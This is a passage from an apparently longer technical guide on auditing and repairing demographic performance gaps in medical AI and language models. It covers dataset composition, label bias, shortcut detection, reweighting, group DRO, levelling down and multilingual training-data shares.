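Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, trained models on the same two datasets with 0%, 50% or 100% women and stressed a different result. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, models trained on the NIH data performed better for men whatever the mix, even when trained only on women. The pattern was reversed in CheXpert, where the models performed better for women.

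The difference lies mainly in which scores the researchers compared. Larrazabal and colleagues compared women's scores under different training mixes. Weng and colleagues compared women's scores with men's under the same mix. One set of invented results can support both conclusions:

| Women's share of training images | AUC for women | AUC for men |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.85 |
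| 100% | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Increasing women's share of the training data from none to half raises their score by 6 points, but men still score higher in every row. An even split would reduce the gap from 11 points to 5, so something else must explain the remaining 5. Weng and colleagues say that the share of women influences performance, strongly for some diseases, but doesn't explain the whole gap.

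The samples differed too. Some patients in the NIH data have as many as 184 images, so a few people can strongly influence a model. Weng and colleagues used one image per patient, choosing one that showed the disease if there was one. They also kept the different disease rates for men and women found in the records, whereas Larrazabal and colleagues made the numbers of cases equal.

Anatomy was one possible reason for the remaining gap. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that breast tissue casts a shadow on an X-ray that can hide signs of lung disease even from human radiologists. Weng and colleagues tested this by cropping off the lower two-fifths of every image, but the gap remained. Anatomy also can't easily explain why the gap for pneumothorax favoured men in one dataset and women in the other.

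They then trained models on each dataset and tested them on both. Large gaps for pneumothorax appeared only when they tested on the NIH images, whichever dataset the models were trained on. So at least part of the cause lies in the test images or their labels. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and it could record a sick patient as healthy if the radiologist wrote only that nothing had changed since the last X-ray. Weng and colleagues found signs that such errors were common, especially in the NIH data, but did not establish that they caused the gap.

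Chest drains are another possible cause of the gap. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is visible on later X-rays. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models were more likely to miss a collapsed lung in patients without a drain, and did worse on patients who had a drain but no collapsed lung. A model that relies on the drain will look more accurate for the sex whose confirmed cases more often have one. It will also miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, since those with a drain are already being treated.

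### When the model predicts the wrong thing

A model can have plenty of data from a group and predict the recorded outcome accurately, yet still treat the group's members unfairly if that outcome was a poor choice of what to predict. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. They cite industry estimates that such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year.

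The programme was meant for patients with complex health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Cost misstates need because sick people cost money only when they get treatment. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that, because access to care is unequal, White patients seek treatment more often than equally sick patients from racial minorities, and so have higher costs. Suppose treating a given level of illness costs $10,000 a year for a White patient and $7,000 for a Black patient, and the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000. If cost rises in proportion to illness, a Black patient has to be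 about 43% sicker than a White patient to qualify.

More records from Black patients would only make the model better at predicting the $7,000. A share-variation test would not reveal the problem either. If the test set also records cost, the two groups could have flat, overlapping curves while the programme turned away sick Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias because they also had evidence of patients' health, including signs of uncontrolled illness. Their main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, which was enough to compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score.

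### Looking for misleading associations before training

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed G-AUDIT, a tool that looks for possible shortcuts in a medical dataset. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) gives an example of such a shortcut. If a cancer clinic photographs lesions beside a ruler and a general clinic doesn't, a model trained on both can learn that rulers indicate cancer. It will then do worse on patients who photograph their own skin with a phone.

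Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, explain how the tool works. It gives two scores to each recorded attribute, such as age, sex, clinic or image size:

- Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the outcome. In terms of the entropy H introduced earlier, it is H(outcome) − H(outcome, given the attribute), with an adjustment for chance.
- Detectability is how well a model can work out the attribute from the image, text or table that the diagnostic model will use.

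An attribute must score high on both to be a likely shortcut. The clinic where an image was taken may predict cancer, but the diagnostic model can't use that unless something in the image shows which clinic it came from. Disease could also reveal an attribute, for example if one clinic sees most of the cancers. When the disease affects how the image looks, the researchers therefore measure detectability separately among people with and without it.

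They tried the tool on ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin images. Image height, image width and year had the highest combined scores, with utilities of about 0.05 and detectabilities of 0.86 to 0.89. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, so the original size must have left other traces, perhaps because it goes with a particular camera or clinic. Skin colour had a detectability of 0.42 but a utility of 0.000, so a model could partly recognise it, but using it would not help predict cancer.

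To estimate how much a shortcut could affect performance, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images and varied how closely it matched the diagnosis. They trained models on these images, then tested them on images where the mark indicated the opposite diagnosis. When the mark was as informative about the diagnosis as the strongest real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is an approximate worst case, since the mark was perfectly visible and its association with the diagnosis was completely reversed.

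They also tested how well models recognised language that stigmatises patients, using 5,201 passages from medical records. In two of three tasks, medical specialty had higher utility than race or sex. But specialty can be a proxy for both, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In intensive-care records used to predict deaths, some of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements, such as an unrecorded temperature.

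Auditors can use G-AUDIT before anyone builds the diagnostic model, but it can't distinguish a shortcut from a real sign of disease, because both predict the outcome and show up in the data. Drenkow and colleagues therefore say that an expert must judge each result. G-AUDIT also covers only recorded attributes.

A low utility offers little reassurance about very small groups. Suppose 30% of the lesions in a dataset are cancers and 1% of the patients belong to B. Even if every lesion from B were a cancer, knowing a patient's group would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about the diagnosis. A model could learn that everyone in B has cancer even though the utility is low. The tool is therefore better suited to finding shortcuts that affect many patients than to showing that a dataset works for a group it barely includes.

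### From pattern to likely cause

Several causes can operate at once, so an auditor should treat each pattern as a reason for a further check.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| B's score rises with its share of the data | Too few examples from B, or one rule that mainly fits A | Enlarge the dataset with the shares fixed, and see whether the gap keeps shrinking |
| B's score rises when either group grows | Too little data overall | Estimate the gain from recruiting anyone |
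| B's score falls when A grows | The groups need different rules | Train a separate model for B |
| Curves are flat and separated | B's outcomes are harder to predict, or its labels are wrong | Have experts recheck a sample of labels from both groups |
| The gap changes direction between datasets | Differences in labels, equipment or treatment | Train on each dataset and test on the other |
| Curves overlap, but B's members are sicker at the same score | The model predicts the wrong outcome | Compare scores with a direct measure of need |
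| An unrelated attribute has high utility and high detectability | A shortcut | Test on data where the association is absent or reversed |

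## Choosing a repair: more data, weights, synthetic examples or separate thresholds

A repair works only if it addresses the cause of the gap. Adding records from group B helps if the model was trained on too few of them, but not if B's records are wrong. Giving B's records more weight can shift a rule that mainly fits group A, but it adds no information about B. Most repairs can also make the model worse for somebody, so an auditor has to measure each group's errors again.

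### Letting a pilot sample guide collection

Before paying for thousands of new records, a team can collect a small sample and use it to estimate how many records it needs from each group. Rolf and colleagues tried this with a model that predicts star ratings from book reviews. Their pilot sample had 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy. They fitted the scaling formula to the pilot's errors, then calculated which mix of new reviews would give the lowest error for whichever genre had the higher error. They drew new training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews with that mix and compared them with sets split evenly and sets that matched the population, which was 38% history.

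Over ten trials, the calculated mix gave the lowest average error for the worse-served genre at every size, without raising the overall error. But the recommended mix depended heavily on which reviews were in the pilot. The recommended number of history reviews ranged from 1 to 200 for a new set of 5,000, and from about 1 to 32,800 for a set of 40,000. The pilot was no larger than the minimum size otherwise used when applying the formula to these reviews, which may be one reason for the spread.

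Rolf and colleagues advise treating the calculated mix of groups as one signal among several, especially when the new dataset will be much larger than the pilot. It seems safer to collect data in stages and recalculate the mix after each one. They cite a 2020 result in which repeatedly collecting data from the group with the worst results raised the lowest accuracy among the groups.

A team can also check whether a group's share of the training data affects performance. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the last stage of training included none of them. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not that stage included any, so recruiting more of them for that model would waste money.

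### New records with the old bias

Adding data from an underrepresented group can widen the performance gap between groups. In *Shedding Light on Underrepresentation and Sampling Bias in Machine Learning*, Zhioua and Binkytė (2023) trained models on Dutch census records of 100 men and between 2 and 100 women, drawing 50 random samples at each size. As the number of women rose, the gaps in true positive rate, false positive rate and overall error grew, and only the gap in AUC did not. The gaps also grew when the researchers kept the number of women at 100 and added men. They report a similar pattern with other types of model and other datasets.

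The likely reason is that women in these records have the favourable outcome less often than men. A model can hardly learn this from the records of two women, so it treats women much like men, but with 100 it can learn to predict the favourable outcome less often for women. Consistent with this, Zhioua and colleagues found that sex contributed more to the predictions as the groups became balanced.

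Adding only women with the favourable outcome narrowed the gaps. Sex contributed more to the predictions in this case too, so its contribution can't be the whole explanation. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 6 of 20 women have the favourable outcome. Adding women at random would leave the women's rate at about 30%. Adding 15 women who all have the favourable outcome would raise it to 21 out of 35, or 60%, the same as the men's. Adding 80 such women instead would raise it to 86%, and the model might then favour women.

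This method distorts the data on purpose. That is easier to defend in lending or admissions, where a low recorded rate may reflect past unfairness, than in medicine, where it would cause false alarms if B really has the disease less often. Zhioua and colleagues similarly expect extra minority data to help in face recognition or the detection of rare diseases, but not in loan decisions when the new records come from the same biased source. Their training sets in this experiment had at most 200 people, so the result may not hold for large datasets.

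### Borrowing data from another source

Teams that cannot recruit more people often add another institution's records. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained chest X-ray models on one of four public datasets, then added a second and tested on images from both. They divided the test images into four groups, by source and by whether the patient was sick or healthy, and recorded the accuracy for the worst group. Adding the second dataset lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of the 108 comparisons, even though two of the four groups came from that dataset.

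In most of those cases, the model seemed to be using the hospital as a shortcut. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one dataset and 1.3% in another. A model trained on both can gain accuracy by recognising which hospital an image came from, but it will then miss more pneumonia at the hospital where it is rarer. Discarding images until the disease rates matched often helped, but it sometimes gave the worst-performing group worse results than training on one or both full datasets.

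*The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) describes a trade-off between the benefit of more data and the harm from data unlike the target population. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) examines this trade-off by ethnic group, using intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, every addition raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly every addition lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". The result for "Other" is shaky because that group was only about 5% of the hospital's patients. A test set of 400 would include about 20 of them, so a single changed prediction would move the group's accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

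Raising a group's share of the training data had no statistically significant relationship with the model's accuracy for that group, and neither did choosing hospitals whose patients resembled the target hospital's. Accuracy improved when the share of a group that the model flagged moved closer to the share that had the outcome. This link is partly arithmetic, because the difference between the two shares cannot exceed the error rate. A team considering an outside data source should therefore train the model with and without it and compare the results for each group.

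### Synthetic examples

A generator is a model that learns from real examples and produces new ones. It might combine what it learned about lesions from thousands of light-skinned patients with the skin tones of a few dark-skinned patients. But it can't learn how a disease looks on dark skin if none of its training images show that.

Trials from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results, and some did not test the repair on real people. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) adapted an image generator with 1,407 images of dark skin, about 8% of a larger collection, and produced 808 synthetic ones. In tests on real images, the synthetic ones carried useful information for outlining lesions. The evaluation data for telling cancers from harmless lesions included synthetic images, so the paper does not treat that result as evidence about real patients. It also gives no results by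 skin tone, which are the most important results for judging this repair.

*DermDiff* (2025) produced 60,000 synthetic skin images and tested models on the Stanford clinic photographs described at the start. Adding the synthetic images to real ones made a model better at recognising darker skin tones and slightly worse at recognising lighter ones. The model was identifying skin tone, which is a much easier task than diagnosing a lesion.

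Adding more synthetic examples doesn't guarantee a better model. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* describes a model trained on 66,000 real chest X-rays and up to 565,000 synthetic ones. On real patients from the same archive, its AUC was 0.770, compared with 0.772 for a model trained on the real images alone. In *SynthCraft*, synthetic health-survey records made for particular ethnic groups lowered the AUC for heart attacks, both overall and within groups. There was little disparity to correct because the original model already performed about equally well for each group.

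*Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* is more favourable to synthetic data. One model trained on synthetic images had an AUC gap by race of 0.014, compared with 0.030 to 0.075 for models trained on real datasets. But *An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data*, which covered 13 datasets, attributes its gains mainly to the larger sample size rather than to new information in the synthetic records. If so, repeating real records might work nearly as well.

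*Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* describes a sound test for synthetic examples. The team sets aside test patients before training the generator, checks its output for near-copies of real people, and measures the final model on the test patients. For this repair, enough of the test patients must come from B, which leaves fewer patients from B for training the generator.

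### Weights

Suppose group B is 10% of the population but only 20 of the 1,000 people in a training set. Its representation ratio is 0.2. The usual weight is the inverse of the ratio, so each B example counts five times in training, and the 20 together count as much as 100. Each example from group A counts 0.90/0.98, or 0.92 times.

The weighted records still describe only 20 people, so if one of them has the wrong diagnosis, the mistake now counts five times. A standard formula for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it gives 1,000²/1,327, or about 754, so an average over the weighted data is only about as precise as an average over 754 people drawn in the right proportions.

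Weights can change a model's compromise between groups. In the earlier cutoff example (4 for A and 6 for B), a model that averages the two cutoffs by group share would set its cutoff at 4.04 if B supplied 2% of the data, and would misclassify 19.6% of B. Weighting B up to 10% would reduce B's error rate only to 18%, because even the correct weights leave B a small minority.

In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, weighting had little effect on models of student and census records and increased the error on book reviews. A similar method helped with photographs and skin lesions, but less than a better mix of data would have.

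Weights can also lose their effect in large neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influenced a network early in training, but that this influence faded as training continued if the network could separate the training examples correctly. Weights magnify the network's mistakes, so they have nothing to act on once it classifies every training example correctly. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect, but Byrd and Lipton saw no principled way to choose the size of the penalty. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that the effect also faded in a new test on small photographs.

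### Resampling and training for the worst-off group

Resampling changes how often the model trains on examples from each group. Oversampling repeats B's examples and has much the same limits as weighting. Subsampling discards some of A's examples until the groups are the same size, which wastes data but gives a network fewer examples to memorise.

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, chooses the model with the smallest value of

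max(average error on A, average error on B)

During training, group DRO keeps a weight for each group and raises it for groups with larger errors. In the cutoff example, it would set the cutoff at 5, where the model is wrong about 10% of each group. B's error rate falls from 20% to 10%, and A's rises from zero to 10%. If B is 10% of the population, the overall error rate rises from 2% to 10%.

Results on real data can be better. Rolf and colleagues compared the methods on many mixes of photographs and of skin images, and group DRO reduced the groups' errors more than balanced sampling did. It also lowered the overall error when older patients made up less than 20% of the skin images. Its advantage shrank as the training mix approached the best one, so part of its benefit comes from compensating for a poor mix.

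Simple balancing is a strong rival. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared these methods on celebrity photographs, bird pictures, pairs of sentences and online comments. They defined groups by combining the correct answer with another attribute, such as blond men. Averaged over the four datasets, accuracy for the worst group was:

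| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% |
| Balanced sampling | 78.4% |
| Subsampling | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% |

Group DRO's lead comes from the sentence-pair dataset, where it scored 78.0% and subsampling scored 68.9%. On the other three datasets, subsampling has the higher average, 82.2% to 81.3%. Subsampling was also about seven times faster. On the bird dataset, it kept only 56 pictures from each of four groups, 224 out of 4,795, and still had the highest average score. The network had already been trained on a large collection of other pictures, which is probably why so few were enough.

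Group labels mattered most when the researchers chose among finished models. Without group labels in the data used to compare the models, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A team that can label only a few hundred records should therefore label those it uses to compare models.

The effect of a repair also depends on how the groups are defined. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) compared several ways of dividing the same data and found that group DRO and resampling helped with some divisions but lowered worst-group accuracy with others. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that, on a small artificial dataset, group DRO corrected about half of the minority examples the model had been getting wrong but reduced accuracy for the majority.

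### Levelling down

A performance gap between groups can close because the model gets worse for the better-served group, which philosophers call levelling down. This looks like an improvement if only the gap is measured.

One common form of reweighting uses both group and outcome. For each combination of the two, it takes the share of the data that combination would have if group and outcome were unrelated and divides it by the actual share. Each person with that combination gets the result as their weight. Zhioua and colleagues found that this kept gaps near zero even when one group was almost absent, provided the dataset was large, but a near-zero gap doesn't show who gained and who lost.

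Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured both. In one of their simulations, B made up 20% of 10,000 people and had a base rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% in A. The overall base rate was therefore 10.7%. The weight for a person with the outcome works out as the overall rate divided by the group's rate, which is 0.79 in B and 1.07 in A. These weights make the model less likely to flag people in B. These are the shares of cases missed, averaged over 3,000 runs (A's follow from the published gaps):

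| | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 41.0% | 38.9% |
| Group B | 30.7% | 36.8% |
| Gap | 10.3 points | 2.1 points |

Reweighting shrank the gap in miss rates between groups A and B by 8.2 points, but 6.1 of those points, or 74%, came from missing more cases in B. Among 10,000 people, there were about 800 cases in A and 270 in B, so the model missed about 17 fewer cases in A and 17 more in B, leaving the total about the same. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a team that looked only at accuracy and the gap would have reported a fairer model with no downside.

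The weights harm the smaller group most because they move both groups towards the overall rate, which is always closer to the larger group's rate. When the group with the higher base rate was the majority, its share of missed cases rose by only 2.0 points.

An auditor can detect levelling down by testing the old and new models on the same people and comparing each group's error. Dividing the rise in the better-served group's error by the fall in the gap gives the share of the narrowing that came from making that group worse off. That share is 74% here and 50% for group DRO in the cutoff example.

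Whether the harm is acceptable depends on the decision. If a clinic has a fixed number of places on a care programme, giving more to one group leaves fewer for another. But missing a tumour in one group doesn't help patients in the other. The same weights may also correct an error in the records. If doctors screen B less often for a disease, B's recorded base rate will be too low, and the weights will raise its predicted risk.

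### Separate models and separate thresholds

A separate model for B avoids any compromise with A but can't learn from A's examples. In the earlier example with 1,000 people, 20 of them from B, and ten shared features, the pooled model's error for B was about 6% above the unavoidable noise. A separate model would have to learn the baseline and all ten features from 20 people. By the same approximation, its error would be about 11/20, or 55%, above the noise.

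Separate thresholds keep the shared model and change only the score at which it flags someone from each group. Suppose the British police used a threshold of 0.9 for Black women and 0.8 for White men. Based on the laboratory's test, false matches would be at or near zero in both groups, but the software would find only 90.1% of the Black women in the database, compared with 98.8% of the White men. Someone would also have to classify the person in each security picture by race and sex before the search.

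Choosing a threshold for B also takes data. If a hospital wants to miss no more than 10% of B's cancers and has 20 confirmed cases, the threshold depends on the two or three lowest scores among those cases.

Tan and colleagues tried a related repair, recalibration, which adjusts a model's scores after training so that they match observed rates. They used 200 held-out patients to fit one adjustment for everybody. They conclude that recalibration generally improved the worst outcomes of adding another hospital's data, but their figures support this only for White patients, whose worst average change in accuracy went from −3.4 to +1.2 points. It went from −4.1 to −5.9 for Black patients, a difference small enough to be chance, and from −3.4 to −13.0 for "Other" patients. Most of the 200 were probably White, so the adjustment would mainly have fitted White patients.

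The law may forbid separate thresholds. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can't lower the cutoff for a group even to correct a known error in the model. Medicine is less restricted, and laboratories already use different normal ranges for men and women in some blood tests. Using race is more contentious, and Ionescu and colleagues note that developers often remove it from clinical models. The researchers suggest separate thresholds as an alternative to reweighting but did not test them.

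### What collection does to the people collected

Collecting more data from a group exposes its members to new risks. Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can subject people to surveillance or take place without their consent. Face recognition software that recognises a group more accurately also makes its members easier to track.

Collecting more data to make a system fairer can mean using people's photographs without their consent, as IBM did with Diversity in Faces. IBM released this dataset in January 2019, the year after the *Gender Shades* audit, to help researchers make face recognition fairer. It contained about a million photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr, with measurements of each face. The photographers had published the pictures under licences that allowed reuse, but IBM had not asked the people in them. NBC News reported this in March 2019, and Illinois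 residents later sued under a state law that requires consent before a company collects facial measurements.

Sony's FHIBE benchmark is the best example so far of collecting images with consent and payment. It cost roughly $74 an image. At that price, a dataset the size of IBM's, about a million images, would cost about $74 million, so this approach is affordable for a test set but may not be for a large training set. Consent and payment also don't determine how the finished software will be used, which may matter more to the people in the pictures than the fee.

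### A decision table

The table starts from the causes that the previous section's tests can suggest. If no repair works, the team should tell users that the model is unreliable for B, or not use it for B.

| Likely cause | Repair to try first | How it can fail | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples from B | Collect more from B in stages, guided by a pilot | The new records repeat an old bias, or the pilot gives unstable advice | B's error after each stage |
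| Too few examples from B, and no way to collect more | Try subsampling, weights and synthetic examples | None of them adds new people from B | Error on real members of B whom neither the model nor the generator has seen |
| Too little data overall | Add records from a similar source | The model learns to recognise the source | Error for sick and healthy people at each source |
| One rule that mainly fits A | Add group membership or a more flexible model, then try group DRO | A loses more than B gains | Each group's error before and after |
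| Scores that mean different things in each group | Set separate thresholds | The law forbids it, or B has too few cases to set one | Both error rates in each group |
| Wrong labels for B | Have experts correct the labels | The experts share the original bias | Agreement with an independent measure |
| Outcomes that are harder to predict in B | Measure something new about people | The new measurement is missing more often for B | B's error with and without it |
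| The wrong outcome | Predict need directly instead of a stand-in such as cost | Records of need may also be incomplete for B | Actual need among people with the same score |
| A shortcut | Balance or remove the misleading feature | The model finds another trace of it | Error where the association is absent or reversed |

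## Language and speech models whose training data cannot be counted

The tests and repairs described so far assume that someone can inspect who is in the training set. Outsiders usually can't do this for large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text in huge collections of web pages, because developers seldom disclose what those collections contain. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) puts the non-English share of the training data for Llama 3, an open model from Meta, at 8%. That figure combines every language except English, so it doesn't show how much of the data is in any one of them, such as Tamil.

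Even with access to the training data, researchers could not count how much of it each group wrote, because web pages rarely identify their author's group. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to work out who wrote each page, and counted dialects instead.

Languages are easier to count than authors, but a language's share of the training data depends on whether an auditor counts documents, words or tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads). Dodge and colleagues studied C4, a public collection of English web pages from April 2019. A filter used to build C4 deleted every page containing a word from a list of banned words. By their figures, the filter removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the words, because the deleted pages were about three times as long as the others.

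A language's share of the data also depends on the total used. Russian has the largest share of FineWeb-2, an open collection covering more than a thousand languages, with 13.3% of its documents according to *Apertus* (2025). But FineWeb-2 leaves out English, which is collected separately in FineWeb. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) counts 30.9 billion documents in the two collections together, which would reduce Russian's share to about 2%. Filtering and sampling before training can change the share again. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, kept only the best-rated 10% or 33% of documents in Russian and 19 other well-supplied languages, and sampled the remaining languages at random.

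### From the web to the training set

Some groups have few pages on the web to begin with. For every 1,000 C4 pages on servers in the United States, Dodge and colleagues found 34 in India, 1 in the Philippines, 0.6 in Pakistan and 0.3 in Nigeria. Each of those countries has tens of millions of English speakers. The figures probably exaggerate the imbalance, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent space on an American server.

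Filters then remove more text. Software labels each page's language, and C4 kept only pages rated at least 99% likely to be English. A page in a dialect, or one that mixes two languages, may fall below such a threshold. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an audit of the Slovak part of FineWeb-2, notes that mistaken language labels affect multilingual web collections generally, and argues that the checks have to come from people who know the language. C4's quality rules then removed lines without closing punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences. These rules suit newspaper articles better than conversations.

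Of the effects Dodge and colleagues measured, the banned-word filter's was the most unequal. The filter removed 42% of the documents that a classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labelled white-aligned. In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31% belonged to clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters covered medicine, law and politics.

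Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for African American English in 12 open collections, using the same classifier. In most of them, it made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents. Most of the 16 automatic filters they tested were more likely to keep white mainstream English than African American English. Filtering for banned words explains only part of the shortage in C4, because the dialect made up just 0.11% of documents without that filter and 0.07% with it.

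Even these small counts are unreliable. The classifier was trained on tweets labelled by location and census data. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of the dialect to check its labels. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those given a probability of at least 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The correction for labelling errors described in an earlier section can't be applied here, because it also requires the share of genuine examples that the classifier misses, which these checks don't provide.

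Counting documents by region is no easier. Al Ghussin and colleagues tried to infer a region for every FineWeb and FineWeb-2 document from its web address, and could assign one to 25.6%. In samples of the labels they rated most reliable, 41% matched the region declared in the page's code and 22% matched the country of its server. The three clues measure different things, since an Egyptian recipe in Arabic may be hosted on a French server at a .com address. Al Ghussin and colleagues stress that none of them identifies the author.

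### One sentence in two languages

Before a language model can process a sentence, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens. Many tokenizers start with bytes, the units in which computers store text. To build the vocabulary of tokens, software repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text, stopping when the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words end up as single tokens, but a language that is rare in the sample gets few merges, so its words stay split into smaller pieces.

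The sentence "The child drinks water" has four words and takes up 22 bytes. Its Tamil equivalent, "குழந்தை தண்ணீர் குடிக்கிறது", has three words but takes up 77 bytes, because each Tamil character takes three bytes. A typical tokenizer would turn the English into about four tokens. The Tamil could become anything from a few tokens to 77, depending on how much Tamil was in the sample used to train the tokenizer.

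Suppose a sentence takes 4 tokens in English and 12 in Tamil. Companies usually charge by the token, so a Tamil speaker would pay three times as much for the same sentence. Fewer Tamil sentences would also fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. A window of 120,000 tokens might hold 30,000 sentences like this in English but only 10,000 in Tamil. Because Tamil is split into more tokens, a token count also overstates its share of the training data. If 3% of a model's training tokens were Tamil, they would contain only about as much content as 1% in English. A word count would understate Tamil's share, since the same content takes fewer words in Tamil.

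A larger vocabulary would help, but it needs more memory. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) used an existing vocabulary of 131,000 tokens and acknowledged that it may have held back smaller languages. They considered it infeasible in practice to build a vocabulary for all 1,834 languages in their data.

### When other languages help a small one

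A model may not need much text in a small language if it can learn from text in other languages, just as one group's examples can sometimes stand in for another's. Foroutan and colleagues tested whether English text helps or harms performance in other languages by training models on 30 languages in two ways. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, predictions in the other languages held steady until English reached about 40% of the data, then got worse. When they fixed the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English on top, English could reach 60% without harming them. So the harm in the first experiment came from having less text in the other languages, and their smaller share did no visible harm by itself.

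English can even make up for missing text in another language. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) trained models on 200 million tokens of Arabic, repeated many times and mixed with English. Adding English improved predictions of new Arabic text as much as having two to three times the Arabic would have, and improved accuracy on school science questions in Arabic as much as having 2 to 13 times the Arabic. Their largest model predicted Arabic best when the mix was only 10% Arabic. An auditor who saw only that percentage might have recommended raising it, which would have made the model worse at Arabic.

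This result has limits. Arabic text is plentiful on the web, and the researchers made it scarce on purpose. Their largest model had 1.43 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is small by current standards, and it remained weak. Models trained only on Arabic scored about 30% on the science questions, where guessing gives 25%, and adding English raised the largest model's score by about 6 percentage points.

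Some pairs of languages work better than others. Longpre and colleagues measured how many tokens a model trained on equal parts of two languages needs to predict the first language as well as a model trained on 42 billion tokens of that language alone. If it needs 84 billion, 42 billion in each language, the second language has neither helped nor hurt. If it needs more, the score is negative. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Languages with the same script helped each other more than those with different scripts, but often one language helped another without being helped in return. Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every other language. The researchers measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the others.

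Adding many languages can also strain a model. Longpre and colleagues calculated that serving four times as many languages equally well takes a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language then needs about 32% less text, because training on one language improves performance in others. Foroutan and colleagues found almost no loss in performance when they increased the number of languages from 25 to 400 in their natural proportions, probably because the added languages had so little text that they took little away from the rest. When they gave small languages more than their natural share, predictions got slightly worse, which they attribute partly to the poorer quality of the text available in those languages. Their results are averages over many languages, so performance in one small language could have dropped sharply without noticeably changing them.

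Borrowing is less predictable in the later stages of training, when developers teach a model particular tasks. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) reports tests from November 2026 in which a model received English examples of four tasks but no Tamil examples. *MGhana-ST* (2026) compares speech-translation models trained on one Ghanaian language with a model trained on four. The paper reports scores in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

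| Language and task | Added training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil, mathematics | English examples | 55.7% | 84.3% |
| Tamil, deciding when to use a software tool | English examples | 70.7% | 91.3% |
| Tamil, retrieval | English examples | 93.7% | 67.0% |
| Ewe, speech translation | Three other Ghanaian languages | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Fante, speech translation | Three other Ghanaian languages | 47.6 | 42.5 |

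The English examples enabled the model to do mathematics in Tamil, but they damaged its Tamil retrieval, which had been working well. Its English retrieval changed by less than 3 points, so a developer who tested only English would have missed the damage. In the Ghanaian experiment, joint training neither helped nor harmed Ga and Twi, but it harmed Fante and Ewe, the languages most in need of help. Fante had the least audio, 1.6 hours, and Ewe was the least related to the others and its data came from a different source.

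*Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) reports a similarly disappointing result. Models trained on 40 small languages were sometimes better at ten languages absent from their training data, but the advantage disappeared once the models were trained on even a few recordings of the new languages. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) reports more encouraging results for text. Adding languages late in training mostly helped those with little data, and only the smallest model got slightly worse, on one of two tasks.

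### Speech recognition and accents

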